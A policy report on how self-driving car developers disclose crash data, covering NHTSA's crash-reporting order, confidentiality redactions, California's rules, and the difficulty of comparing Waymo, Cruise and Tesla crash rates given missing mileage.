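# Developer secrecy and public learning about AI safety: evidence from self-driving cars

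## Publicity, disclosure and candour in self-driving programmes

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in California in 2009. Several American companies have since put them into traffic, in some cities with nobody in the driver's seat. When one of these cars crashes, what the public learns depends a good deal on which company was running it. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, publishes its mileage and lets the public read its crash descriptions. For most of a year, Tesla marked every crash description for its robotaxis as confidential.

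A developer's secrecy about safety raises two questions that need different evidence: whether the public and regulators learn less, and whether more people get hurt. A company can hide facts from the public that the regulator already has, or facts that would have made it look better, and it can hide a great deal and still run safe cars.

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same choice. Many of them publish *system cards*, reports on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Lawmakers have begun to require some of this disclosure, notably in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains.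 All developers covered by the act must publish a report when they release a new model, but much of the basic content listed by another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), is quite thin, such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

### Who, or what, is driving

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At *Level 2*, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human must always supervise. At *Level 4*, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, and needs no human driver. Both definitions appear in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and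 oversees recalls.

Companies usually test Level 4 cars with a *safety driver*, an employee who watches the road from the driver's seat and takes over when something goes wrong. Tesla calls its in-car employee a safety monitor. A *disengagement* occurs each time the system hands over control or the human takes it. NHTSA counts a prototype as an ADS whether or not a safety driver is aboard.

Tesla sells Autopilot and Full Self-Driving to ordinary car owners, and both are Level 2 features, despite the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla therefore has one crash record for its robotaxis and another for its customers' cars, and it can be open about one without being open about the other. It released its robotaxi crash descriptions in May 2026. Six months later, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) were still working with redacted federal records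 on the customers' cars.

People can also take part remotely. A *teleoperator* drives the vehicle from elsewhere, while a *remote assistant* only advises it. The difference matters a lot for working out what went wrong in a crash, but the federal data use one code for both roles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, examined the federal reports on Level 4 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Every crash recorded as having a remote person and no driver in the car was Cruise's, and every crash recorded as having no operator was Waymo's, although Waymo uses remote assistants too. Differences between crashes sorted by this field would therefore partly reflect how the two companies fill in forms. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, found the remote code in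 only one of 22 Tesla reports, although teleoperators had also been driving in two earlier crashes.

### Crash records

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order* has required companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles with driving automation. Each report has coded fields, such as speed and injuries, and a free-text account of what happened, called the *crash narrative*. A company may ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative as *confidential business information*.

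A count of crashes means little without *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. For cars, exposure is vehicle miles travelled, which companies do not have to report, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers look for *police-reportable crashes*, those serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to police. Teoh and colleagues classed only 22% of 736 Level 4 crashes as police-reportable, even counting the doubtful ones.

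### Three things that pass for transparency

*Publicity* is attention a company seeks for its product. *Public disclosure* is the release of safety facts that outsiders can check or use. *Candour* is telling a regulator every material fact, including facts the regulator has not asked about.

Publicity and disclosure are easy to confuse, because companies advertise with safety statistics. Waymo says its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver" (quoted in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*). On its own, that claim is publicity. But Waymo also releases its mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could do their own calculation, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. Waymo's most striking figure, a 94% reduction, doesn't conflict with these because it covers only crashes with serious injuries or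 worse. Tesla also publishes safety statistics, and Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA in June about "serious statistical problems" in them.

Candour involves more than filing the required reports. NHTSA can seek penalties from a company that fails to answer the order "timely, fully, or truthfully", but the order is mainly about crashes, and some of the most useful warnings come before anybody crashes. In August 2025 a robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, made a wide right turn and stopped partly in the oncoming lane. Zoox then searched its driving data and found 62 occasions on which its cars had crossed a lane line unnecessarily. It discussed the problem with NHTSA as it investigated, according to its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). Manufacturers must report safety defects once they identify them, so Zoox's disclosure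 was not entirely voluntary, but the regulator could hardly have asked for the count before Zoox made it.

### Three audiences

Safety facts can reach the public, the regulator and rival companies, and each uses them differently. The regulator can demand more data or press for a recall. Members of the public decide whether to ride in the cars and whether to welcome them in their city, and outside researchers check the companies' claims. Rivals can learn from another company's failure or judge a competitor's progress.

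Tesla argued for secrecy on the grounds that it would "suffer financial harm" if competitors could use its crash data to assess its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Anyone can download NHTSA's public file, so a company cannot use it to inform the public without also informing its rivals. A confidentiality claim withholds information from both, but NHTSA still receives the full text. Redaction by itself is therefore not evidence of poor candour, and a company can publish plenty while giving its regulator a misleading account of the most important crash.

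Secrecy towards rivals can also have a safety cost. In May 2025 Zoox reported that its software could lose track of a person lying right beside a stopped or barely moving car, and that the car might then drive off. Any other company could read that notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), and test its own cars for the same fault. (Whether any did is another matter.)

### Six programmes compared

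The entries below are judgements about each programme as a whole, and a single label hides some unevenness.

| Programme | Publicity | Public disclosure | Candour with regulators | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | High | High: crash narratives, plus mileage by city and year | No known concealment; NHTSA is checking whether one recall fix worked | Driverless service in several cities |
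| Cruise | High | Mixed: crash reports, little mileage | Poor: a partial account of its worst crash | Closed |
| Uber | High at launch | Low | Little asked of it in Arizona, little volunteered | Sold after a fatal crash |
| Tesla (robotaxi) | Very high | Low until May 2026; narratives since then, little mileage | Full text to NHTSA; one injury entry corrected later | Operating, with a federal audit open |
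| Zoox | Moderate | Mixed: nearly complete narratives, little mileage | Good on crashes, weaker on certification | Federal approval for paid rides |
| Apple | None sought | Only what California required | No known dispute | Cancelled before launch |

How much publicity a company sought is a poor guide to how much it disclosed or how candid it was. Tesla sought attention and withheld its crash descriptions, while Waymo, Zoox and others filed detailed ones. Zoox drew less attention, and its typical crash narrative gives the whole sequence of events with only the street names removed, as in the account of a Las Vegas rear-end collision in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-15638* (2026). Cruise sought attention too, running full-page newspaper advertisements in 2023 that called humans terrible drivers. A few months later, one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and Cruise left this out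 of its first written reports to NHTSA about the crash.

Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives from 2021 to 2024, before Tesla's robotaxi service opened, contained some redaction and that companies had blacked out a few completely. Tesla differed by blacking out every narrative completely.

Zoox shows that a company can be very open about a crash and still be much too confident that its vehicles meet safety standards. On May 8, 2025, a scooter rider hit one of its stopped robotaxis, and the car began to move with the rider on the ground beside it. Zoox paused all its driverless cars, reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and offered the agency a call. But in 2022 the company had announced that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met every applicable federal safety standard, while others in the industry sought exemptions. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles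 and found "multiple apparent noncompliances" (*Investigation AQ23001*, 2025). Zoox then applied for an exemption, which the agency granted on condition that Zoox remove or cover up its statements of compliance.

Good disclosure does not guarantee that a repair works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. Most of the incidents now under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

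### Chronology

- Waymo: Google's tests began in 2009, Waymo became a separate company in 2016, and its public robotaxi service opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.
- Uber: the company offered rides in self-driving test cars in Pittsburgh in 2016, halted its tests when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and agreed to sell the unit in December 2020.
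- Apple: California gave it a permit to test on public roads in 2017, and it dropped the project in 2024 without ever offering a ride.
- Cruise: General Motors bought the company in 2016, Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, fourteen months after the dragging crash.
- Zoox: Amazon bought the company in 2020, and in July 2026 Zoox won the first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls, as Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reported.
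- Tesla: robotaxi rides began in Austin in June 2025, and on September 3, 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service there, while NHTSA opened NHTSA's *Investigation AQ26002* (2026) into its safety certification the same day.

### Why six companies are weak evidence about cause

A handful of companies is enough to trace how information gets lost. Tesla's robotaxi crash narratives are the clearest example. The public file first listed 17 crashes with the narratives blacked out, and later listed the same 17 with the text restored. Comparing the two versions shows what the redaction hid, without data from any other company.

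Crash rates are much harder to explain, partly because there is no reliable rate for most of these companies. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, put Tesla's robotaxis at one crash every 57,000 miles, but that figure is based on only 14 crashes and an estimated 800,000 miles. By comparison, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the period Teoh and colleagues studied. The missing mileage belongs to the companies that disclose least, so the gap is not random.

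Even if every company published its mileage, they would still differ in their software, cities, operating years and use of safety drivers. San Francisco accounted for 78% of Cruise's driverless crashes that were possibly police-reportable, but 39% of Waymo's. Even within Waymo, under one disclosure policy, the crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, although the Austin figure rests on two crashes. If crash rates can vary this much between cities, a comparison of six companies cannot isolate the effect of openness.

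Safety might also lead to openness, since a company whose cars rarely crash has less to lose by publishing its record than a company whose cars crash often. Openness and safety would then be correlated even if openness had prevented no crashes.

The counts also depend on how hard a company looks. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links to its cars may report more crashes than its competitors simply because it hears about more of them. Zoox's 62 lane crossings are on record because Zoox searched for them. If a rival has no such number on file, its cars may be better or it may not have looked.

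## How a crash becomes a public record

Suppose that on Tuesday, March 3, 2026, a driverless robotaxi turns right and knocks over a cyclist. The impact bends a wheel, but the cyclist gets up and walks home. The public can read about the crash only after several steps, most of which the company takes.

The federal rule is the Standing General Order. NHTSA issued it in June 2021, using its power under the vehicle safety law to order companies to file reports, instead of writing a regulation. The order binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it (106 in May 2026), not car owners. The current version expires in April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, according to its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), in which it also answered critics of the order.

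### The company hears about it

The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company has *notice* of it. NHTSA counts information from any source and in any form as notice, including news stories, lawsuits and customer complaints, whether or not the company has verified it. A robotaxi company usually knows of a crash almost at once, because its cars carry many sensors and send data back. The maker of a Level 2 car may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. According to NHTSA, a company that has filed a report must pass on certain new facts it receives, but has no duty to look for more.

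In comments filed in May, Consumer Reports (2026), a US nonprofit that tests products and campaigns on safety, called the reliance on notice a significant weakness. It cited Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system involved in two fatal crashes. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the data links to send crash information. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of a fatal crash in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month later. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes.

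NHTSA kept the definition, correctly pointing out that it already covers information from every source, not just data from the car. This doesn't answer the objection, because even a broad definition of notice covers only information that reaches the company, and very little reached Ford. Carmakers with better data links also end up with longer public lists of crashes, so the rule gives companies a mild reason not to find out about them.

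### Which crashes count

The order defines a *crash* as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A car that makes two other vehicles collide is involved in the crash even if nothing touches it. The order covers a crash only if the automated system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash, though a failed attempt to switch it on also counts. The period starts 30 seconds before the impact partly because a system may hand control back to a human just before it.

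After that, the deadline depends on how serious the crash was. The table compares NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the version in force since June 2025. It omits an amendment from August 2021. A *vulnerable road user* is anyone not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. "Monthly" means the report is due by the 15th of the following month.

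| What happened | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days |
| Vulnerable road user | One day, with an update on day ten, if involved at all | One day, with an update on day ten, if involved at all | Five days, if struck |
| Air bag deployed | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
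| Vehicle towed away | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | Five days for an ADS; no longer a trigger for Level 2 |
| Any other ADS crash | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the ADS car was the only vehicle or did the hitting |
| Nothing to report | Monthly report saying so | Monthly report saying so | No report |

The robotaxi company in the example has until Sunday, March 8, because weekends do not extend the five-day deadline. Under the 2023 version, it would have had to report by March 4 and again on March 13. If its car had scraped a parked van and done $600 of damage, the report would be due on April 15. If the van had bumped the stopped robotaxi and done the same damage, no report would be required. Civil penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

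A driver using a Level 2 system can now run off the road and need a tow truck without the crash entering the federal data, if no air bag deploys, nobody dies or goes to hospital, and the car hits no pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized this change in particular and said that companies were already "drastically" underreporting.

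A less obvious change narrowed the wording on vulnerable road users. Until 2025, a Level 2 crash was reportable if a cyclist had allegedly influenced the driving, for example if the car swerved around a bicycle and hit a wall. Now that crash is reportable only if somebody is struck or it meets another of the serious criteria. If an ADS had been driving, the same crash would still go into a monthly report.

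### NHTSA's reasons, and the bill

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the agency's reasons for the cuts. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies contacted it directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. Under the old rules, a carmaker, a software developer and an operator might all report the same crash, which added little and sometimes confused NHTSA's staff. The agency also found that fender benders seldom gave it anything to act on.

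Most of this is persuasive. The weakest part is the reliance on companies to make contact voluntarily, because a tight deadline matters most for a company that is reluctant to do so.

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting under the shorter rules, down from 31,319. It expects 9,574 reports and updates annually and allows two hours for each: an hour of an engineer's time, and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. The labour comes to about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of an estimated 110 companies. Some of the drop in hours comes from better estimates and companies' greater practice at reporting, rather than from the shorter rules. An NHTSA analyst needs about 15 minutes to review most reports.

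The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and self-driving developers, says these figures are too low. Its members must check whether every crash they hear about is reportable, but NHTSA counts only the time they spend on the reports they file. Between 2018 and 2022, the agency received about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year on average under an older reporting programme. More cars also have Level 2 features each year, and roughly half of new vehicles offered them in model year 2025.

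The complaint about the accounting seems fair, but the cost is small either way. If the true cost were ten times NHTSA's figure, it would be about $24 million a year, or less than two dollars for each of the roughly 15.7 million vehicles sold for model year 2025. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation nonetheless proposes to drop Level 2 reporting, shorten the 30-second window to five seconds and exclude minor damage. Its stronger argument is a separate one, that rules on this scale should go through the full process for making a regulation.

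### What the company may black out

The company files its report through an online portal, and it has to file even if it disputes what happened.

It may ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential:

- the version of the automated system (the 2023 order covered hardware and software versions, and the current one covers the version's name or other designator);
- whether the car was within its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work;
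- the narrative.

NHTSA ruled out secrecy for everything else in advance. It reasoned that police forces and existing crash databases already make that kind of information public, and it told companies that it gave no assurance of confidentiality.

The company claims confidentiality by ticking a box beside the field. The portal then hides the whole answer for the system version and the operating domain. In the narrative, the company must also bracket the words it considers secret, and the portal replaces them with a redaction notice in the public copy. Ticking the box without adding brackets does not keep any of the narrative confidential. The company then emails NHTSA's chief counsel a letter supporting the claim, a certificate, and the full and redacted versions of the report. One request can cover every report submitted at the same time.

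A company can put one pair of brackets around the entire narrative, as Tesla did for its robotaxis, even though the brackets are meant to make companies choose their redactions carefully and NHTSA asks for claims to be "narrowly tailored". If the company has filed the request properly, the text stays hidden from the day of the request until the chief counsel rules on it, and the order sets no deadline for the ruling.

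NHTSA says it cannot give the withheld text to state governments either. A state transport department that wants to know why a robotaxi hit someone on its roads therefore has only the redacted public file, unless it gets the facts some other way.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection but argues that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation did not defend redaction in its comments. Tesla's worry about rivals may be a reason to hide a software version, but it is a much weaker reason to hide which way a cyclist was going. NHTSA told its critics that it is bound by federal law on business secrets and would keep reviewing what it could release.

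### The monthly file

NHTSA publishes the reports once a month as spreadsheets. The cyclist's crash would appear under March 2026, without the day. The agency removes personal details and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. If the company updates the report, the new version keeps the same report number, so a reader can compare the two versions.

The spreadsheet reproduces what the company wrote, apart from redactions and a few reference fields. NHTSA warns that first reports may be incomplete, and that companies have sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an ADS or the reverse. Some commenters wanted independent verification, but the agency refused, saying it would delay reports that are valuable because they arrive while the evidence is fresh. The agency does check police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies have missed.

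Speed is a good reason to accept an unverified first report if somebody corrects it later. But companies never update the first report for most crashes. NHTSA expects them to update only 4% of five-day ADS reports and 9% of Level 2 ones. Since 2025, companies have had to update a five-day report only when they learn something materially new about one of nine listed fields, and they no longer have to update monthly reports.

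### What the order never collects

The order does not require companies to report mileage, the number of cars they run, or near misses. For example, it does not require a report when a robotaxi crosses a lane line without hitting anything, as Zoox's did.

Several commenters asked NHTSA to require more data, including mileage and near misses, but the agency declined. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a tool designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. NHTSA can request mileage during an investigation if needed, and it said that reporting near misses would add to the burden on companies.

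The burden argument is stronger for near misses than for mileage. Somebody would have to define a near miss, and companies would have to search their driving data for them. A robotaxi operator already knows its mileage and could report it as one number a month. Reporting mileage would be harder for Level 2 cars, since some makers get little data back from them. NHTSA's other argument, that it can ask for mileage later, holds for the agency but not for outsiders, who cannot open an investigation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the data are of limited use without mileage, but the changes it recommends do not include reporting mileage.

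### California's forms, and the trouble with disengagements

California had its own reporting system years before the federal order. A company testing self-driving cars there had ten days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death, using a form called OL 316. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) posted the forms online. OL 316 had no $1,000 threshold and also covered crashes in which a human was driving the test car, so the state's records included minor collisions that would not qualify for the federal file today.

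Companies also sent the California DMV an annual report of their disengagements and test mileage. News outlets used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. This was a bad measure of safety, because a safety driver may take over to avoid a crash, as a precaution, or because the test is finished. The DMV eventually concluded in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules that the counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

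The company also had a lot of control over the number. Imagine two companies whose cars each make 20 mistakes in 10,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to step in whenever they have doubts, and they do so 100 times. The second tells its drivers to wait, and they step in only for the 10 mistakes that look certain to end in a crash. The first company scores 100 miles per disengagement and the second scores 1,000, although the second put everyone on the road at more risk. A company could also improve its score by testing on easier streets. None of this proves anyone cheated, but nobody could interpret the score without knowing what each company had told its drivers.

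On April 28, 2026, California approved new rules that replace disengagement reports with reports of *system failures*, meaning malfunctions or degradations that stop the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving and lead the test driver to take over. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the other new data: hard braking, mileage, and *immobilizations*, in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to intervene. The DMV is phasing in some of the reporting duties. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, these duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the car needs a driver.

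The industry had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, and the California DMV agreed that system failures had more to do with safety, which is probably true. But the company still decides whether its driver took over because of a failure or out of caution. It is also unclear how a company should classify a mistake such as misjudging a cyclist's path when every component works as designed, and such mistakes are among the most important to know about. Hard braking is less open to dispute because the car's data show it, but the DMV dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of each event.

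One of the new records starts with the police rather than the company. According to Inside Global Tech, since July 2026 police in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. These notices record some bad driving that ends without a crash.

California now collects the mileage data that NHTSA declined to require, but its crash reporting has moved closer to the federal system. A company that wants to change its driverless testing permit must give the California DMV the crash reports it sent to NHTSA over the previous year, so the state's file will also omit crashes below the federal reporting thresholds. NHTSA says it wants to replace the "patchwork" of state rules, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants a national system that prohibits separate state reporting. If such a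 prohibition took effect while the federal order still omitted mileage, California would lose its mileage reports and the federal order would not replace them.

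## How crash reports become a crash rate

NHTSA's monthly file lists crashes but no miles, so turning it into a rate takes mileage from another source:

*crash rate = comparable crashes ÷ exposure*

Researchers usually give crash rates per million vehicle miles. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires counting crashes the same way for both. When two human drivers hit each other, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the traffic totals include both drivers' miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own car and its own miles. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for 2022, which show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet exactly as good as the average driver would have a rate of 3.3, and comparing that with 1.9 would make it look over 70% worse than average.

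### How the more open company can look worse

The file also holds only the crashes that companies report, so:

*observed rate = true rate × share of crashes reported*

Two hypothetical robotaxi companies, Alder and Birch, each drive 10 million miles in the same city. Alder's cars crash 40 times, and Alder reports all 40 crashes. Birch's cars crash 80 times, but Birch reports only 32. The public record shows 4.0 crashes per million miles for Alder and 3.2 for Birch, so Birch looks 20% safer even though its cars crash twice as often.

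With these true rates, Birch will look safer whenever the share of crashes it reports is less than half of Alder's share. Birch's share may be lower because its cars send back less data, not because it is hiding crashes. An outsider cannot correct for this from the file, because calculating the share requires knowing how many crashes went unreported.

In most comparisons, human drivers are in Birch's position. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019 were never reported to police, including about a third of those with injuries. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial damage until June 2025. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that people would normally report to police. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) gives the company's full tally as 20 contacts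 of any kind. The crash rate for those miles is therefore 2 or 20 per million, depending on what one counts.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The insurance institute's study tried to compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers. Its researchers started with the federal crash reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed some in stages.

| What remained | Number | What dropped out |
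|---|---|---|
| Federal reports | 1,692 | |
| Separate incidents | 977 | Updates and duplicates, such as General Motors and Cruise both reporting a Cruise crash |
| Crashes on public roads with the system driving | 736 | 239 incidents off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes, plus two with unusable narratives |
| Possibly police-reportable crashes | 159 | 577 crashes too minor to report |
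| Those with no driver in the car | 105 | 54 others, nearly all with a driver aboard |
| Waymo's | 64 | Cruise's 41 |

The cut from 736 to 159 required the most judgement. The researchers could not rely on repair cost or on whether a tow truck came, because robotaxis carry expensive sensors in exposed places, and a light bump can leave the car unable to drive itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of the federal reports up to 2026, supports this. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was, even though the self-driving car was disproportionately the one stopped and hit.

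The three researchers read every narrative and judged whether the same crash in an ordinary car would have been police-reportable, answering yes, maybe or no. Any crash in which an air bag went off counted as a yes. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They then counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raised Waymo's crash rate.

The human crash rate comes from police-reported crashes and government traffic estimates for the same four metropolitan areas. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet go. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so the data are consistent with a reduction of 60% to 75%.

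The filter greatly lowered Waymo's crash rate. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes among the 736, and dividing all 372 by its mileage gives 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers marked as a definite yes gives 0.5. A critic or a promoter of Waymo could get either number from the same public records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a similar unfiltered rate of 4.8 to 6.3 reports per million miles, based on an estimated 100 to 130 million miles.

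### Readable narratives and published mileage

The institute's result depended on two kinds of information, and Waymo was the only company that supplied both. Despite the redactions, the researchers could judge all but two of the narratives. If every company had blacked out its narratives completely, as Tesla later did, they would have had to rely on coded fields such as injuries and air bags, and would have lost most of their sample.

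The narratives were not enough to calculate a crash rate without mileage. The researchers classed ten Zoox crashes and 50 Cruise crashes, including those with safety drivers, as possibly police-reportable, but could not turn either number into a rate. Tesla's robotaxis have a rate only because outsiders estimated their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to bar companies from redacting a whole narrative and require them to report mileage by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. Waymo supports stronger reporting rules, according to Axios.

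Even a readable narrative can omit facts about the crash. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to code the narratives, then compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. In 20 of 112 crashes with an air bag deployment, the model classified the crash as too minor to report because the narrative never mentioned the air bag. The same thing happened with 18 of 241 injury crashes. The institute's researchers avoided the air bag problem by checking the coded field.

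The companies' wording also seems to affect who appears to have hit whom. The coded points of contact showed 26 crashes in which the self-driving car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the narratives. Human readers may do better, but they read the same text. This casts some doubt on the institute's finding that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but it doesn't affect the total.

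Jang also found a way to assess companies that publish no mileage. Every ordinary two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so human drivers as a group hit others as often as they get hit. The number of times a fleet gets hit from behind is a rough indicator of how much it drives, and can be compared with the number of times it hits someone else. Counting only the more serious crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Cars that brake abruptly would get hit more often and look better on this measure than they should. The measure also cannot show how often a fleet crashes overall, and without Waymo's cars the estimate is very imprecise (anywhere from 0 to 45 per 100).

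### How far to trust the 68% figure

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the coding was subjective. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. For Waymo's true rate to be that high, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor, or 45%. Jang's version of the test was somewhat more inclusive, classing 26.8% of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would shrink the reduction relative to the human rate from 68% to about 61%.

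Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures. A human-driven car always has somebody in it, but 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed. Among the driverless crashes Jang studied, 44% of those with a passenger involved an injury, compared with 14% of those with an empty car. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between self-driving and human crashes to empty vehicles. Part of the benefit is real, since a person who isn't in the car can't get hurt, but it isn't evidence of how well the car drives. This problem doesn't affect the overall crash rate.

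The breakdowns by type of crash are based on very few crashes. The 91% reduction in hitting the car ahead is based on two. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. The injury result is more reliable. It is based on 14 crashes and leaves out seven in which nobody recorded how badly, if at all, people were hurt. If all seven caused injuries, Waymo would still have had about 72% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

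The human crash rate has weaknesses too. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. The researchers could not adjust for time of day, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat that average without driving as well as a careful person. The results apply only to Waymo, in four cities, up to the end of 2024. In the accompanying news release, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, described the cars as safer "on a limited scale."

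### Waymo and Cruise compared

Cruise is the only other company with enough driverless crashes in the study to make a comparison worth trying. It had 41, of which 38 happened in 2023. Its mileage has to come from scattered announcements. Cruise (2022) told its California regulator in December 2022 that it had driven over 600,000 driverless miles, and it announced its millionth the following February. The car news site GM Authority reported that the total passed three million in July 2023, and its *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024) gives a total of about five million by late October. These totals are consistent. Cruise gave its first driverless ride in November 2021, so all of the miles fall within the study's period.

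Dividing the institute's count of 41 crashes by Cruise's rounded figure of five million miles gives roughly 8 crashes per million miles. This estimate was calculated for this report, and neither the institute nor Cruise published it. Allowing for chance variation in the crash count alone, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 11.

Comparing overall crash rates is unfair to Cruise, whose rate was about six times Waymo's. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where its crash rate was lower than in San Francisco, and most of its miles date from 2024, after Cruise had stopped. Cruise's crashes were mainly in San Francisco in 2023. In that city and year, Waymo had six crashes in 2.46 million miles, or 2.4 per million, nearly double its overall rate.

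Cruise had 32 crashes in San Francisco, but nobody outside the company knows exactly how far it drove there. It can hardly have driven more than its national total of five million miles, so its rate was at least about 6 crashes per million miles. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) put all companies' driverless testing at 3.27 million miles in the year to November 2023. Cruise drove 63% of that, or about 2.1 million miles, according to Claims Journal (2024). Taking that figure as a lower limit on its San Francisco mileage gives a rate of at most 15 or 16 crashes per million miles.

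The true rate was probably nearer the bottom of this range, because the state's mileage total covered only testing, not commercial service. Waymo accounted for about 1.2 million of the test miles, but its own figures show 2.6 million driverless miles in California in 2023. Cruise's total probably omits many miles too.

Comparing the same city over roughly the same period therefore puts Cruise's crash rate at between two and a half and six times Waymo's. Waymo's rate is based on only six crashes, so even the lower figure is shaky. Cruise's cars probably crashed more often, but the size of the gap is unclear, and whether Cruise's secrecy had anything to do with it is a separate question. The main missing fact is how many driverless miles Cruise drove in San Francisco, which the company must have known.

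### The same city, with every scrape included

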